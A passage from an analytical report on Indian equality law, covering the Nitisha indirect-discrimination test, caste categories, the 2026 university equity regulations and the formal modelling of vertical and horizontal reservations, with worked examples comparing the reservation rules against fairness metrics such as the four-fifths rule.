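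### The equality articles and whom they bind

Article 14 forbids the state from denying any person equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. Article 15(1) forbids it from discriminating against citizens on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 16 guarantees citizens equal opportunity in state employment and adds descent and residence to the forbidden grounds. Articles 15 and 16 also let the state make special provision for disadvantaged groups, including reservations.

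The grounds of discrimination listed in Articles 15 and 16 do not include language. Article 29(2) does include it, but only for admission to educational institutions that the state runs or funds. Articles 15 and 16 partly protect region, through place of birth and, for state jobs, residence. In 1955 the Supreme Court let a state medical college charge outsiders a fee that residents did not pay, because residence is not the same as place of birth.

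"The state" includes the national and state governments, local authorities and other bodies whose finances, functions and administration the government dominates. Public-sector banks and public universities are included, but private banks ordinarily are not. A welfare department that buys a scoring model from a private company must still comply with Articles 14 and 15 when it uses the scores.

Two provisions apply directly to private conduct. Article 17 abolishes untouchability and forbids anyone to practise it. Article 15(2) forbids anyone to exclude citizens from shops, hotels and restaurants on the Article 15 grounds. In 2011 the Supreme Court read "shops" broadly enough to include a private medical college. A claimant could argue that the word also covers a lender or a delivery platform, but a court would have to accept that extension. Even then, the provision concerns access to the service,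 not the price or ranking a customer gets.

### What private organisations must do

Statutes and regulators' rules fill some of the gaps.

| Who has the duty | Source | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Code on Wages 2019, in force since November 2025 | Sex discrimination in pay and recruitment for the same or similar work |
| Anyone | Protection of Civil Rights Act 1955 | Denying a job, goods or services on the ground of untouchability |
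| Anyone outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes | Prevention of Atrocities Act 1989 | Listed crimes against members of those groups, including economic boycott |
| Public and private bodies | Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016 | Disability discrimination by purpose or effect, unless it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim |
| Banks | Reserve Bank of India guidelines, 2003 | Discrimination in lending by sex, caste or religion |
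| Online sellers and platforms | Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules 2020 | Discriminating between consumers "of the same class" |

Only the disability statute comes close to a general ban on indirect discrimination. The 1955 and 1989 Acts are criminal laws about what one person does to another. The 1955 Act helps victims by requiring courts to presume that an offence against a Scheduled Caste member was committed on the ground of untouchability, but neither Act makes a neutral practice unlawful because of its results. Muslims and Other Backward Classes have no equivalent of either Act.

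Suppose a private employer's screening model selects Dalit applicants at half the rate of other applicants, although nobody gave it caste data or meant to exclude anyone. That gap could support a disparate-impact claim in the United States, but in India the employer has probably broken no law. The Anti-Discrimination and Equality Bill of 2016, which would have covered private employers, never became law.

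A private bank has a clearer duty, because the Reserve Bank's guidelines name caste and religion. The guidelines also let banks take part in credit schemes for weaker sections of society, so they do not require identical terms for every borrower. But they give no test for when a neutral credit score discriminates. An online platform has even less guidance, since the e-commerce rules do not define what makes two consumers members of the same class.

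Courts can also reach private companies through their regulators. In Pragya Prasun v. Union of India (2025), an acid-attack survivor could not open a bank account because the digital identity check required customers to blink. The Supreme Court ordered the government and financial regulators to make such checks accessible, which affects both private and public banks.

### Formal and substantive equality

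Judges have understood equality in two ways. Under formal equality, the state has to treat similar people alike, and it does not matter if the same rule harms one group more. Under substantive equality, judges also look at the disadvantages people start with, so a neutral rule can be unlawful if it preserves an unjust arrangement.

Air India v. Nergesh Meerza (1981) shows how little the formal view can require. The state-owned airline retired air hostesses much earlier than male cabin crew and dismissed those who married within four years of joining or became pregnant. The Supreme Court struck down the pregnancy rule but upheld the marriage rule and an earlier retirement age. It reasoned that hostesses were a separate class of employee, and that the constitution forbade discrimination based "only" on sex, not discrimination based on sex combined with other considerations.

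The Court had taken a more substantive view in State of Kerala v. N. M. Thomas (1976). Kerala gave clerks from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes extra time to pass the tests they needed for promotion, and the Court held that this was compatible with equal opportunity. The case concerned what the state may do to help a disadvantaged group. It remained unsettled for another 45 years whether people could challenge a neutral rule because it harmed them more than others.

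### Nitisha and the army's neutral rules

The Supreme Court of India formally recognised indirect discrimination on 25 March 2021, in *Lt. Col. Nitisha & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors*. Women officers in the army had served on short-service commissions, which last a fixed number of years. Men could move to a permanent commission, which lasts until retirement. In 2020 the Court ordered the army to consider women for permanent commissions too, and that September a special board assessed 615 women on what the army described as the same terms as men.

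The medical standard required officers to be in SHAPE-1, the army's top category, which covers mental health, hearing, limbs, general physical condition and eyesight. Men had to meet it when the army considered them for a permanent commission, after five or ten years of service, usually between the ages of 25 and 30. Many of the women had served much longer because the army had refused to consider them earlier, and they had to meet the same standard between the ages of 40 and 50. A man with a permanent commission did not lose it if his health later declined.

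The board also used the officers' annual confidential reports, but only those from their early years, and ignored what the women had achieved since. Superiors wrote these early reports when women could not get permanent commissions, so the superiors had little reason to grade the women carefully, and the women had little reason to seek the courses and postings that would have improved their records.

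Finally, a woman had to score at least 60% and match the lowest-scoring man who had received a permanent commission from the corresponding batch. The army defended this comparison by citing a limit of 250 permanent commissions a year.

The Court struck down the comparison with the lowest-scoring man as arbitrary and irrational. It kept the medical standard but told the army to apply it to each woman's health as it was in her fifth or tenth year of service. Women who met that standard and had scored 60% were entitled to permanent commissions, subject to disciplinary and vigilance clearance. The army also had to review how its reports and cut-off would affect later batches of women.

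### The two-stage test from Canada

Article 15 does not mention indirect discrimination, so the Court looked at American, British, South African and Canadian law. It chose the test from Fraser v. Canada, a 2020 case about the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Officers who worked fewer hours by sharing a job could not make up the lost pension contributions, while officers who took unpaid leave could. The job-sharers were mostly women with young children.

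As Supreme Court Observer's *Court Recognises Indirect Discrimination, Strikes Down Army's Gender Discriminatory Promotion Practices* summarises it, the test has two stages:

1. Does the rule have a disproportionate effect on a particular group?
2. Does it reinforce, perpetuate or exacerbate that group's disadvantage?

At the first stage, the army's medical rule disproportionately excluded women because they faced it at an older age. At the second, it prolonged a disadvantage that the army had created by refusing to consider them earlier. LiveLaw's *Lt. Col. Nitisha vs Union of India* highlights the judgment's distinction between wrongs that individuals commit and those that result from the impersonal workings of institutions. The army's wrong was mainly institutional, because its timetable could exclude women officers even if nobody disliked them.

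An employer can still try to justify its rule. Judges then ask whether the rule is necessary for successful job performance and whether a less discriminatory alternative would suffice. They should give the employer's view some deference without accepting generalisations. Because this test is tied to jobs, a court would have to adapt it for a welfare department that uses a model to find fraud, or a public bank that scores borrowers.

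### Proof without statistics

The Court declined to set a numerical threshold and held that a claim cannot fail solely because the claimant has no statistics. It relied partly on a European Court of Human Rights case about Roma children in Croatia. According to LawStreet Journal, fifteen Roma challenged their placement in Roma-only classes, and the European court accepted that people can prove indirect discrimination without statistical evidence.

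A fairness toolkit only calculates statistics from a table of groups and outcomes. The army case would have been hard to put into such a table because the special board considered only women, so its results included no men to compare them with.

A tester could have included the men whom the army had assessed years before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of officers are in the top medical category at 28 and 60% at 45, whatever their sex. If the army examines men at 28 and women at 45, the impact ratio is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. The army's rule discriminated through this age difference, so a tester who treats age as a legitimate reason for a difference in health could miss the discrimination. The tester could not compare officers of the same age, because the data include no women of 28 and no men of 45, and a statistical model that adjusts for age could attribute the whole gap to age.

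The Court accepted that statistics can be useful, quoting the legal scholar Sandra Fredman's observation that, without data, selection tests that appear scientific and neutral might never come under scrutiny. An impact ratio can therefore help a claimant at the first stage of the test, but a ratio above 0.8 does not settle that stage in the employer's favour. The ratio also cannot show whether a rule worsens an existing disadvantage or whether the employer needs the rule.

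This approach suits a country where many organisations have no record of caste. A Dalit applicant could rely on testimony, documents about a model's design, or the history of the requirement the model enforces. The approach is less helpful for developers, who cannot know in advance how large a gap a court will tolerate, and it leaves judges free to reach different conclusions.

### How courts have used the doctrine since

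The Supreme Court soon extended the doctrine from sex to disability. In Ravinder Kumar Dhariwal v. Union of India (2021), it held that disciplining a paramilitary officer for conduct connected with a mental disability was indirect discrimination. The officer had to show only that disability was one of the factors behind the treatment.

In Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India (2024), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to caste. Several states' prison manuals gave cleaning work to castes they associated with it and let higher castes cook. The Court found direct discrimination in those assignments, and indirect discrimination in rules that divided work by prisoners' supposed customary roles. It also ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers. This prevents officials from using the column to assign work, but it also removes data that researchers could use to check whether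 prisons still treat castes differently.

Supreme Today's *Discrimination in Public Employment* describes another case in which the Supreme Court invoked the prohibition of indirect discrimination, this time for a Scheduled Tribe candidate for a public job. The Court held that officials should not deny a person's substantive rights because of a procedural defect that can be corrected. Supreme Today says the case extended the doctrine from gender to caste and tribe, although the prison case had already applied it to caste.

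Other cases have gone the opposite way. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Missed Opportunity for the Supreme Court of India* discusses a woman with a learning disability who scored 50% in an admissions process. The cut-off was 64% for people with learning disabilities, 57.6% for Other Backward Classes, and 32% for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and people with other disabilities. The commentary argues that the 64% cut-off was indirect discrimination, but the Court did not use the doctrine. A tester could easily have found the gap by comparing the cut-offs.

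*Indirect discrimination and substantive equality in Nitisha* welcomes the result in the army case but argues that the reasoning does not fully fit the judgment's own account of substantive equality and creates barriers to later claims. The judgment does contain some tension of this kind. The Court wanted judges to examine institutions closely, but it also said that they could not review the army's medical standards unless those standards were manifestly arbitrary and had no rational connection to the army's purposes. It could help the women mainly because the army had applied the standards at the wrong time. A claimant who objected to the standards themselves would have had a much harder case.

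Gandhi (2021) concentrates on discriminatory intent in *Nitisha v. Union of India*. The Court said that direct discrimination depends on intent and indirect discrimination on effects. Claimants therefore need not prove intent in cases of indirect discrimination, but a difficulty remains with direct discrimination. Suppose a public bank's model uses caste as an input because it improves predictions, and nobody at the bank wishes to harm Dalits. British law would treat this as direct discrimination whatever the motive, and the bank could not justify it. Under the Indian Court's wording, the bank could argue that it had no discriminatory intent, and that its use of caste was at most indirect discrimination and open to justification.

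### Subdividing the Scheduled Castes

Even when the law clearly applies, the legal category may be too broad a group to test. In State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh (2024), six of seven Supreme Court judges held that states may divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups when they allocate reservations. This overruled a 2004 decision that had treated the Scheduled Castes as a single class that states could not divide. The case concerned a Punjab law that gave two communities, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs, first preference for half of the Scheduled Caste quota.

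A state that subdivides the category needs evidence that some communities are more disadvantaged or less well represented than others, and courts can review its choice. The state cannot give one community the entire quota. The judgment allows subdivision but does not require it. Telangana, in southern India, divided its 59 Scheduled Castes into three groups in 2025, with separate quotas of 1%, 9% and 5%.

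A test that treats the Scheduled Castes as one group can miss the differences that led states to subdivide the category. Suppose a public bank approves 40% of General Category applicants. It receives 1,000 applications from Scheduled Caste members, half from each of two communities, and approves 44% of the first and 24% of the second. The combined approval rate for Scheduled Caste applicants is 34%, so the impact ratio is 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold. For the second community alone, the impact ratio is 0.60, which is below the threshold.

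Testing every community separately is rarely practical, because most would have too few applicants for a reliable result. Where a state has drawn up official subgroups, a tester can use those instead. But these subgroups are based on evidence about education and public jobs, and the communities that do worst in those areas may not be the ones that do worst under a credit model. Each state's subgroups also apply only within that state, so a national bank cannot use one set everywhere.

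### Religious limits on Scheduled Caste status

A 1950 presidential order limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. It originally included only Hindus, and Parliament added Sikhs in 1956 and Buddhists in 1990. The Quint's *Supreme Court's Caste Verdict Deepens Exclusion of Dalit Muslims, Christians* points out that the Scheduled Tribe and Other Backward Class categories have no such religious limit.

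The Supreme Court enforced the rule strictly on 24 March 2026. Chinthada Anand, a pastor born into the Madiga community, a Scheduled Caste, had accused several people of threats and casteist abuse under the 1989 Atrocities Act. The Court upheld the decision to quash the case because he was a practising Christian, even though he still held a Scheduled Caste certificate. The Indian Express' *'Bar is absolute'* quotes the judges as saying the bar "admits no exception". The Court dismissed a petition to review the ruling on 15 July, according to Prokerala's *SC dismisses review plea against ruling denying SC status* (2026).

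The ruling concerns benefits and protections that depend on Scheduled Caste status. Article 15(1) still forbids the state to discriminate against any citizen, including Dalit Christians, because of caste. A test of whether an office follows its reservation rules should therefore use the legal category of Scheduled Caste, but a test of whether a public bank discriminates by caste should count Dalit Christians and Muslims with other Dalits, if the bank can identify them.

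Scheduled Caste converts to Christianity or Islam may be difficult to identify. The Hindustan Times editorial *Caste and the Indian reality of exclusion* argues that many converts keep their conversion out of official records to avoid losing protection, which distorts the census and other data. A data set may therefore list some Christians and Muslims as Hindu and Scheduled Caste, and their number is unknown.

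Conversion can also complicate claims to the other categories. Tamil Nadu issued an order allowing certain converts to Islam to claim the status of Backward Class Muslims. The Supreme Court upheld a decision striking down the order, as Choudhury reports in *Person who converts from Hinduism to Islam can't claim Backward Class Muslim*, so a category open to Muslims in general can still exclude a person who converted to Islam.

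The religious limit could still change. A constitutional challenge to the 1950 order has been before the Supreme Court for more than twenty years. A government commission under K. G. Balakrishnan, a former chief justice, has been studying the question since October 2022, and in April 2026 the government extended its term for a third time, to 10 June, according to The Indian Express' *Panel examining SC status for Dalits post-conversion gets a third extension* (2026). In 2007, an earlier commission recommended including Dalit Christians and Muslims, but the government rejected its advice in 2022. On 16 September, before the Balakrishnan commission had submitted its report, Asianet News' Kannada article *ಇಸ್ಲಾಂ, ಕ್ರಿಶ್ಚಿಯನ್ಗೆ ಮತಾಂತರವಾದ ದಲಿತರಿಗೆ SC ಸ್ಥಾನಮಾನವಿಲ್ಲ?* cited unnamed sources who expected the commission to recommend keeping the limit.

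### The 2026 university regulations

A dispute over university rules has raised the question of whether upper-caste people can also be victims of caste discrimination. It began with a 2019 petition by the mothers of Rohith Vemula and Payal Tadvi, two students who died by suicide after allegedly facing caste discrimination. The mothers wanted stronger safeguards than those in the 2012 rules of the University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian universities. On 13 January 2026, the commission issued new equity regulations that required institutions to set up equal opportunity centres and equity committees to handle complaints.

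The new regulations contain two overlapping definitions, which The Indian Express' *From definitions to action, how 2012 UGC equity guidelines vary from 2026* (2026) sets out:

- **Discrimination** is unfair, differential or biased treatment of anyone on grounds of religion, race, caste, gender, place of birth or disability. It includes distinctions with the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal treatment in education.
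- **Caste-based discrimination** is unequal treatment that people suffer because of their caste or tribe, if they belong to the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes.

The general definition covers indirect discrimination, since an effect is enough, and it protects students of every caste. The caste definition protects only the listed groups, and petitioners from the General Category challenged it in the Supreme Court. They argued that it left them "completely remediless" and wrongly presumed that caste discrimination runs in one direction, according to NDTV's *Supreme Court Stays UGC 2026 Rules, 2012 Regulations Continue* (2026). They also objected that the regulations had no adequate way to handle false complaints. Groups representing marginalised students welcomed the regulations, and supporters of the regulations argued that those students need targeted protection.

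"Completely remediless" looks like an overstatement, because a General Category student who suffers caste discrimination fits the general definition. The judges noticed this overlap and asked why the commission needed the narrower definition. Supporters of the narrower definition can answer that caste is a hierarchy, and that treating insults directed up the hierarchy the same as insults directed down it would ignore the reason for having the rule.

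Fairness measures involve a similar choice. Demographic parity and equalized odds, like the general definition, treat a gap against Brahmins and an equal gap against Dalits as the same failure. A tester who followed the caste definition would report only gaps that harm the three listed groups. This would focus on the people with the longest history of exclusion, but it would miss a system that unfairly favoured one of those groups over the General Category. Neither version would necessarily find harm based on language, since the 2026 definition dropped language and ethnicity, which the 2012 rules had included. *Supreme Court stays 2026 UGC regulations on caste-based discrimination* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant asked whether the new rules would help a student from southern India who was humiliated by classmates in the north over regional origin.

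The Court suspended the regulations on 29 January 2026, calling some provisions ambiguous and open to misuse, and ordered that the 2012 rules continue in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *Centre to set up panel to revisit UGC equity regulations* (2026) reports that the government told the Court on 5 November it was considering a committee to revisit the regulations. The suspension was still in force on 5 December. A three-judge bench under the chief justice may hear the petitions on Monday 7 December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC To Hear Pleas On UGC Regulations* (2026).

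## Formal models: India's reservation rules as a definition of fairness

Indian law also contains a rule for deciding which applicants get a fixed number of public jobs or university seats. The courts have developed this rule since 1992, and economists have expressed it mathematically. It is as precise as any fairness measure, but an authority that applies it correctly can fail demographic parity, equalized odds and the four-fifths rule at the same time. Some of the experts Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed saw reservations as a possible basis for algorithmic fairness in India.

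### Vertical and horizontal reservations

In Indra Sawhney v. Union of India (1992), India's Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of reservation. Vertical reservations set aside posts for Scheduled Castes (SC), Scheduled Tribes (ST) and Other Backward Classes (OBC). Horizontal reservations guarantee a minimum number of posts to groups whose members come from every caste, such as women and people with disabilities.

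At the national level, the vertical shares are 15% for SC, 7.5% for ST and 27% for OBC. In 2019 Parliament added 10% for Economically Weaker Sections, meaning people outside those three categories with an annual income below 800,000 rupees. The remaining 40.5% of posts are open.

Applicants of any caste can compete for an open post. A Scheduled Caste (SC) applicant who scores high enough takes an open post and leaves the reserved posts for other SC applicants, so vertical reservations operate "over and above" the posts a group wins on its scores. Suppose an employer reserves two of its ten posts for SC applicants, and three of the eight highest scorers are SC. Those three take open posts and two more SC applicants take the reserved ones, for a total of five. If the quota were only a minimum, the first three would already have satisfied it.

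Horizontal reservations work as minimums. Justice Lalit (2020), in *Saurav Yadav & Ors. versus State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors*, describes a 2007 case in which Rajasthan's recruitment commission treated a horizontal reservation as a vertical one. The commission had 59 open posts and had to give at least 11 to women. The 59 highest scorers included 11 women, so appointing those 59 people would have met the minimum. Instead, the commission took the top 48, who included all 11 women, and gave the last 11 posts to other women. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because women selected on their scores count towards the minimum.

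Neither kind of reservation amounts to demographic parity, which depends on how many people from each group apply, while the quota does not. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 posts, 15 of which are reserved for SC applicants. If 50 of the applicants are SC, the reserved posts alone give them a selection rate of 30%. If 300 are SC, the same 15 posts give them a rate of 5%.

An authority must also decide whether a horizontal guarantee covers all posts together or each vertical category separately. Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of U.P. (1995) concerned medical colleges that had to give 112 of 746 seats to special groups, such as dependants of freedom fighters, and took 110 of those seats from the open category. The Supreme Court recommended that authorities divide such guarantees among the vertical categories in future, and most now do.

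The choice between an overall guarantee and a separate one for each category can change the result even when the percentages stay the same. Lalit gives the example of 100 seats with a 30% guarantee for women. Women win 30 seats, which satisfies an overall guarantee. But they win only 11 of the 50 open seats, four fewer than a separate 30% guarantee for the open category would require.

### The older rule and its failure

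The 1995 judgment also set out a procedure in which the authority fills the open posts by score, then each reserved category by score, and then checks the horizontal guarantees. If a category has too few women, the authority replaces the lowest-scoring men with the next highest-scoring women. The court said that officials should place these women in "their respective social reservation categories". Many authorities took this to mean that only women from the general category could be brought into open posts at this stage.

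*Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2019) formalized this procedure and showed how it fails. The problem arises even in a small case, where an employer has four posts. Three are open, and at least one of these must go to a woman. The fourth is reserved for an SC applicant.

| Applicant | Score | Older rule | Rule since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General man | 90 | Open post | Open post |
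| General man | 88 | Open post | Open post |
| General man | 86 | None | None |
| SC man | 85 | SC post | SC post |
| SC woman | 80 | None | Open post guaranteed to a woman |
| General woman | 70 | Open post guaranteed to a woman | None |

The three highest scorers are general men, so the employer has to replace the one who scored 86 with a woman. Under the older rule, the SC woman cannot take this place because she has declared her caste category, so it goes to the general woman, who scored 70. The only SC post goes to the SC man. The SC woman is not hired, although she scored ten points more than the general woman.

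Sönmez and Yenmez call this complaint justified envy. To define it, let S be the people who hold posts in one category, such as the open posts, and let g(S) be the number of guaranteed places they fill:

g(S) = sum over groups t of min(members of t in S, places guaranteed to t)

A rejected applicant j, who is eligible for that category, has justified envy of a selected applicant i if

score(j) > score(i) and g(S without i, plus j) ≥ g(S)

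In other words, j scored higher, and swapping the two would not leave another guarantee unmet. The SC woman's complaint meets this definition because she would fill the women's place as well as the general woman. The man with 86 has no such complaint against the SC woman under the new rule, because putting him in her place would leave no woman in an open post.

The older rule also gives some people a reason to hide their caste. If the SC woman had applied without declaring hers, she would have won the open place as the highest-scoring eligible woman. Declaring membership is optional in India, but officials can often infer it from a surname or a diploma. Sönmez and Yenmez report that officials in parts of the country used such clues to deny women open places they were entitled to, and that local authorities sometimes appeared to organise this.

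Authorities followed the older rule for 25 years, and applicants often challenged the results. In June 2021, Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,067 Supreme Court and state high court cases about horizontal reservations.

Their remedy is to let women of every caste compete for the women's places among the open posts. They call it the two-step minimum guarantee rule:

1. Fill the open posts from all applicants. Give the guaranteed places to the highest scorers in each protected group, then fill the remaining places by score.
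2. Fill each vertical category's posts in the same way, from its members who do not yet have a post.

In the example, the SC woman takes the open post guaranteed to a woman, the men who scored 90 and 88 take the other two open posts, and the SC man takes the SC post.

### Saurav Yadav and the police recruits

The Supreme Court rejected the older rule in December 2020, in a dispute over police jobs in Uttar Pradesh. The state had started recruiting 41,610 constables in 2013 and was still filling the last 3,295 posts in 2019. It gave 188 open posts to general-category women, the lowest-scoring of whom had 274.8928 marks. Twenty-one OBC women had scored higher, among them Sonam Tomar with 276.5949, but the state did not consider them for these posts. By contrast, all OBC, SC and ST men who scored above the men's open cut-off of 313.616 received open posts.

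The state had once argued for treating women of all castes alike. In a related case in 2016, a judge of the Allahabad High Court rejected that argument as "malicious and motivated", and the state then followed the court's approach. The high courts of Rajasthan, Bombay, Gujarat and Uttarakhand let women from reserved categories compete for the open women's places, but those of Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh did not.

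Lalit held that the state's original argument had been correct, because keeping women from reserved categories out of these places would turn the open posts into a quota for everyone else. He also held that the older rule misread the 1995 judgment, which had never required this exclusion. The Court ordered the state to offer jobs to the OBC women who had scored above 274.8928. The general-category women kept their jobs because there were enough vacancies for everyone.

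The Court left the choice of procedure to the authorities but approved one from the Gujarat High Court that amounts to the two-step rule. In the High Court's example, 17 of 51 open posts must go to women, but only ten of the 51 highest scorers are women. Officials remove the seven lowest-scoring men and go down the merit list until they find seven more women, whose "category does not matter". Any SC men removed can still compete for SC posts.

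Even judges can make mistakes when they apply such a rule. In another part of Lalit's 100-seat example, the older approach gives open women's places to general-category women ranked 87th and 88th overall, while an SC woman ranked 86th gets no place. Lalit corrects this by replacing only the woman ranked 88th. But his example implies that at least seven women rank between 51st and 79th, and only four places are available, so under Gujarat's procedure neither the 87th nor the 88th woman would get one.

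The Court has since extended the principle to shortlisting. Mittal (2026) reported the ruling in January 2026 in *Reserved Category Candidates Scoring Above Open Cut-Off Entitled To Open Category Posts*. An authority that uses software to draw up a shortlist therefore cannot compare SC applicants only with one another if they have beaten the open cut-off.

In April the Court applied the same reasoning to disability (Mittal, 2026, *Horizontally Reserved PwD Post In Unreserved Category Open To SC/ST/OBC Candidates*). An electricity company in West Bengal had given an OBC applicant an open post reserved for a person with a disability. According to Verdictum (2026), the Calcutta High Court had preferred a general-category applicant with lower marks, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

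### Why only one rule satisfies the law

The 2020 judgment did not order every authority to use the two-step rule. But Sönmez and Yenmez prove that no other rule meets the Court's requirements if each applicant has at most one horizontal claim. They express those requirements as four conditions:

- The authority fills as many horizontal guarantees as the applicants allow.
- No rejected applicant has justified envy.
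- No post stays empty while an eligible applicant has none.
- A member of a reserved category who is entitled to an open post, including a guaranteed one, receives that post and does not use up a reserved one.

In the four-post example, the conditions allow only one allocation. At least one open post must go to a woman. If the general woman gets it and the SC woman gets nothing, the SC woman has justified envy. The employer cannot avoid this by giving the SC woman the SC post, because her score entitles her to the open one. So the SC woman gets an open post. The men with 90 and 88 must get the other two, since anyone who displaced them would have a lower score and would not be needed to fill a guarantee. The SC man is then the only eligible person left for the SC post, which the employer cannot leave empty.

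This proof depends on translating the judgments into the right conditions. In *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India*, Aygün and Turhan (2023) argue that Sönmez and Yenmez's verbal description of the simpler case, without horizontal reservations, contains an error. Aygün and Turhan state that case formally and prove that only the over-and-above procedure fits. Their criticism does not affect the proof for the two-step rule, which uses formal conditions throughout.

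A more practical limit is that the model makes everyone eligible for open posts, but some recruitment rules exclude from them people who have used a concession for reserved categories, such as a higher age limit or a lower fee. The women in the police case had used no such concession, so the Court did not have to decide how the rule would apply to people who had.

### What the fairness measures make of the two rules

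A tester who saw only the results of the four-post example would calculate the following figures.

| | Older rule | Rule since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Men selected | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Impact ratio by sex | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SC applicants selected | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| General applicants selected | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Impact ratio by caste, lower rate divided by higher | 0.67 | 0.50 |

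The ratio by sex is the same under both rules because one woman replaces another. The ratio by caste changes, but it makes the lawful result look worse. The group with the lower rate also changes, from SC applicants to general applicants. A tester who always divides the SC rate by the general rate would see the ratio rise from 0.67 to 2.00 and conclude that the selection now passes the four-fifths rule.

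Combining caste and sex does not solve the problem. Under the older rule the employer selects no SC women, and under the new one it selects no general women. The ratio of the lowest group's selection rate to the highest group's is therefore zero under both rules. A tester has to check which group has the lowest rate and compare its members' scores with those of the people selected.

The lawful result fails demographic parity for both sex and caste. Testing for equalized odds also requires a record of who would do the job well, which the reservation rules do not use. If everyone who scored at least 80 would do it well, the employer selects both capable SC applicants but only two of the three capable general applicants, so the true-positive rates differ and the result fails equalized odds too.

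Six applicants are far too few for a statistical test, but a larger sample would not remove the disagreement. If the employer had 400 posts in the same proportions and 100 applicants of each kind, with scores close to those in the table, every selection rate and ratio would stay the same, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gaps. An employer who replaced SC women with lower-scoring general women to improve the caste ratio would be returning to the practice that the Supreme Court struck down.

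### Applicants with several horizontal claims

The law is less settled when one person belongs to several protected groups. Suppose an employer has two open posts and must give at least one to a woman and at least one to a person with a disability. The applicants are a disabled woman who scored 90, a man who scored 80, a woman who scored 70 and a disabled man who scored 60. The disabled woman gets the first post. If she counts toward both requirements, the man who scored 80 gets the second. If she counts only as a woman, the disabled man gets it, and if she counts only as a person with a disability, the other woman does.

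| How the employer counts the disabled woman | Who gets the second post |
|---|---|
| Towards both guarantees | The man with 80 |
| Towards the women's guarantee only | The disabled man with 60 |
| Towards the disability guarantee only | The woman with 70 |

Sönmez and Yenmez prefer to count each person towards one guarantee. They note that many Indian authorities announce a separate number of posts for each combination of category and group, which suggests this method. To avoid arbitrary results, they match people to guarantees to fill as many guarantees as possible with the highest-scoring people available. In this example, the disabled woman would count towards the disability guarantee, and the woman who scored 70 would get the second post.

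Counting a person towards every guarantee she meets can have the odd effect that one candidate loses his place because another withdraws. If the disabled woman withdrew, the employer would need both the other woman and the disabled man to meet its guarantees, so the man with 80 would no longer be hired.

In *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2019, revised November 2026), Aygün and Turhan show that this difficulty disappears when one protected group lies entirely inside another. India's disability law, for example, reserves 4% of posts for people with disabilities, including 1% for people who are blind or have low vision. With 100 posts, an authority that counts a blind person towards both guarantees needs to select at least four people with disabilities. If it counts each person only once, it needs to select at least five, because the 1% is then added to the 4%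 instead of being included in it, as the statute provides.

For these nested groups, Aygün and Turhan give a procedure that starts with the smallest group and works outwards. They prove that it produces the highest-scoring selection that meets every guarantee. Counting each person towards only one guarantee can bring in more people from the protected groups but lower the scores of those selected. Odisha, a state in eastern India, requires authorities to count people towards every guarantee they meet. Elsewhere, authorities can choose either method.

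### Unfilled seats for Other Backward Classes

Another dispute concerns what happens to OBC seats when there are too few OBC applicants. In government recruitment, authorities cannot give unfilled SC, ST or OBC posts to people from other categories. But in Ashoka Kumar Thakur v. Union of India (2008), the Supreme Court said that unfilled OBC seats in universities should revert to general-category students. It did not explain how, or whether applicants from the other reserved categories could compete for them.

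Suppose a college has one open seat, one SC seat and one OBC seat, but no OBC applicants. The applicants are two general students with 95 and 85 and two SC students with 90 and 70. The college can fill the empty seat in two ways:

- **Forward transfer:** it fills the open and SC seats first, with the students who have 95 and 90. The empty seat then goes to the best remaining applicant, the general student with 85.
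- **Backward transfer:** it adds the empty seat to the open seats and starts again. The students with 95 and 90 now take the two open seats, and the SC student with 70 takes the SC seat.

Aygün and Turhan report that forward transfer gives the highest scores overall. But in this example the SC student with 90 uses up a reserved seat, while a general student with 85 gets the open seat. Backward transfer avoids this but admits a student with 70 instead of one with 85. Backward transfer seems closer to the over-and-above principle, although the Court has not said which method is correct.

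The national admissions system for engineering colleges has used repeated runs since 2015, according to *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019). Aygün and Turhan formalised backward transfer in *How to De-Reserves Reserves* (2021). In *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025), the college repeats the process until every OBC seat is filled or every applicant has a place.

The system's designers had first suggested letting other students take OBC seats at a lower priority. Aygün and Turhan (2023), in *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action*, write that the authorities refused because they feared the open cut-off could fall below the OBC cut-off. The designers, whom Aygün and Turhan quote in *How to De-Reserves Reserves*, mention the more practical obstacle that admissions authorities dislike changing software that works.

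The 2008 judgment also suggested that the OBC cut-off should be at most 10 marks out of 100 below the general cut-off. According to Aygün and Turhan, the economists Sönmez and Ünver interpreted this as a 10-mark bonus for OBC applicants, who would then compete with everyone else for the OBC seats. Aygün and Turhan give a counterexample in which the general cut-off is 100 and an OBC applicant with 89 marks competes for the OBC seat against a general applicant with 98. The bonus raises the OBC applicant's score to 99, which wins the seat, but the OBC cut-off is then 89, 11 marks below the general cut-off.

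Aygün and Turhan think the suggestion itself is flawed. In their second example, two OBC applicants who scored 91 and 90 win the OBC seats when the open cut-off is 100. Then a new general applicant with a score of 102 takes the only open seat. The lowest permissible OBC score rises to 92, so both OBC applicants lose their seats to general applicants who scored 100 and 98. The applicant with 98, who had no seat before, gains one because a stronger competitor applied.

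Their examples show that a fixed bonus and a fixed gap between cut-offs are different rules, not that a bonus is a bad policy. A college using a bonus would need to stop describing it as a way to keep the cut-offs within 10 marks. Their criticism concerns the first version of Sönmez and Ünver's paper.

### What the models leave out

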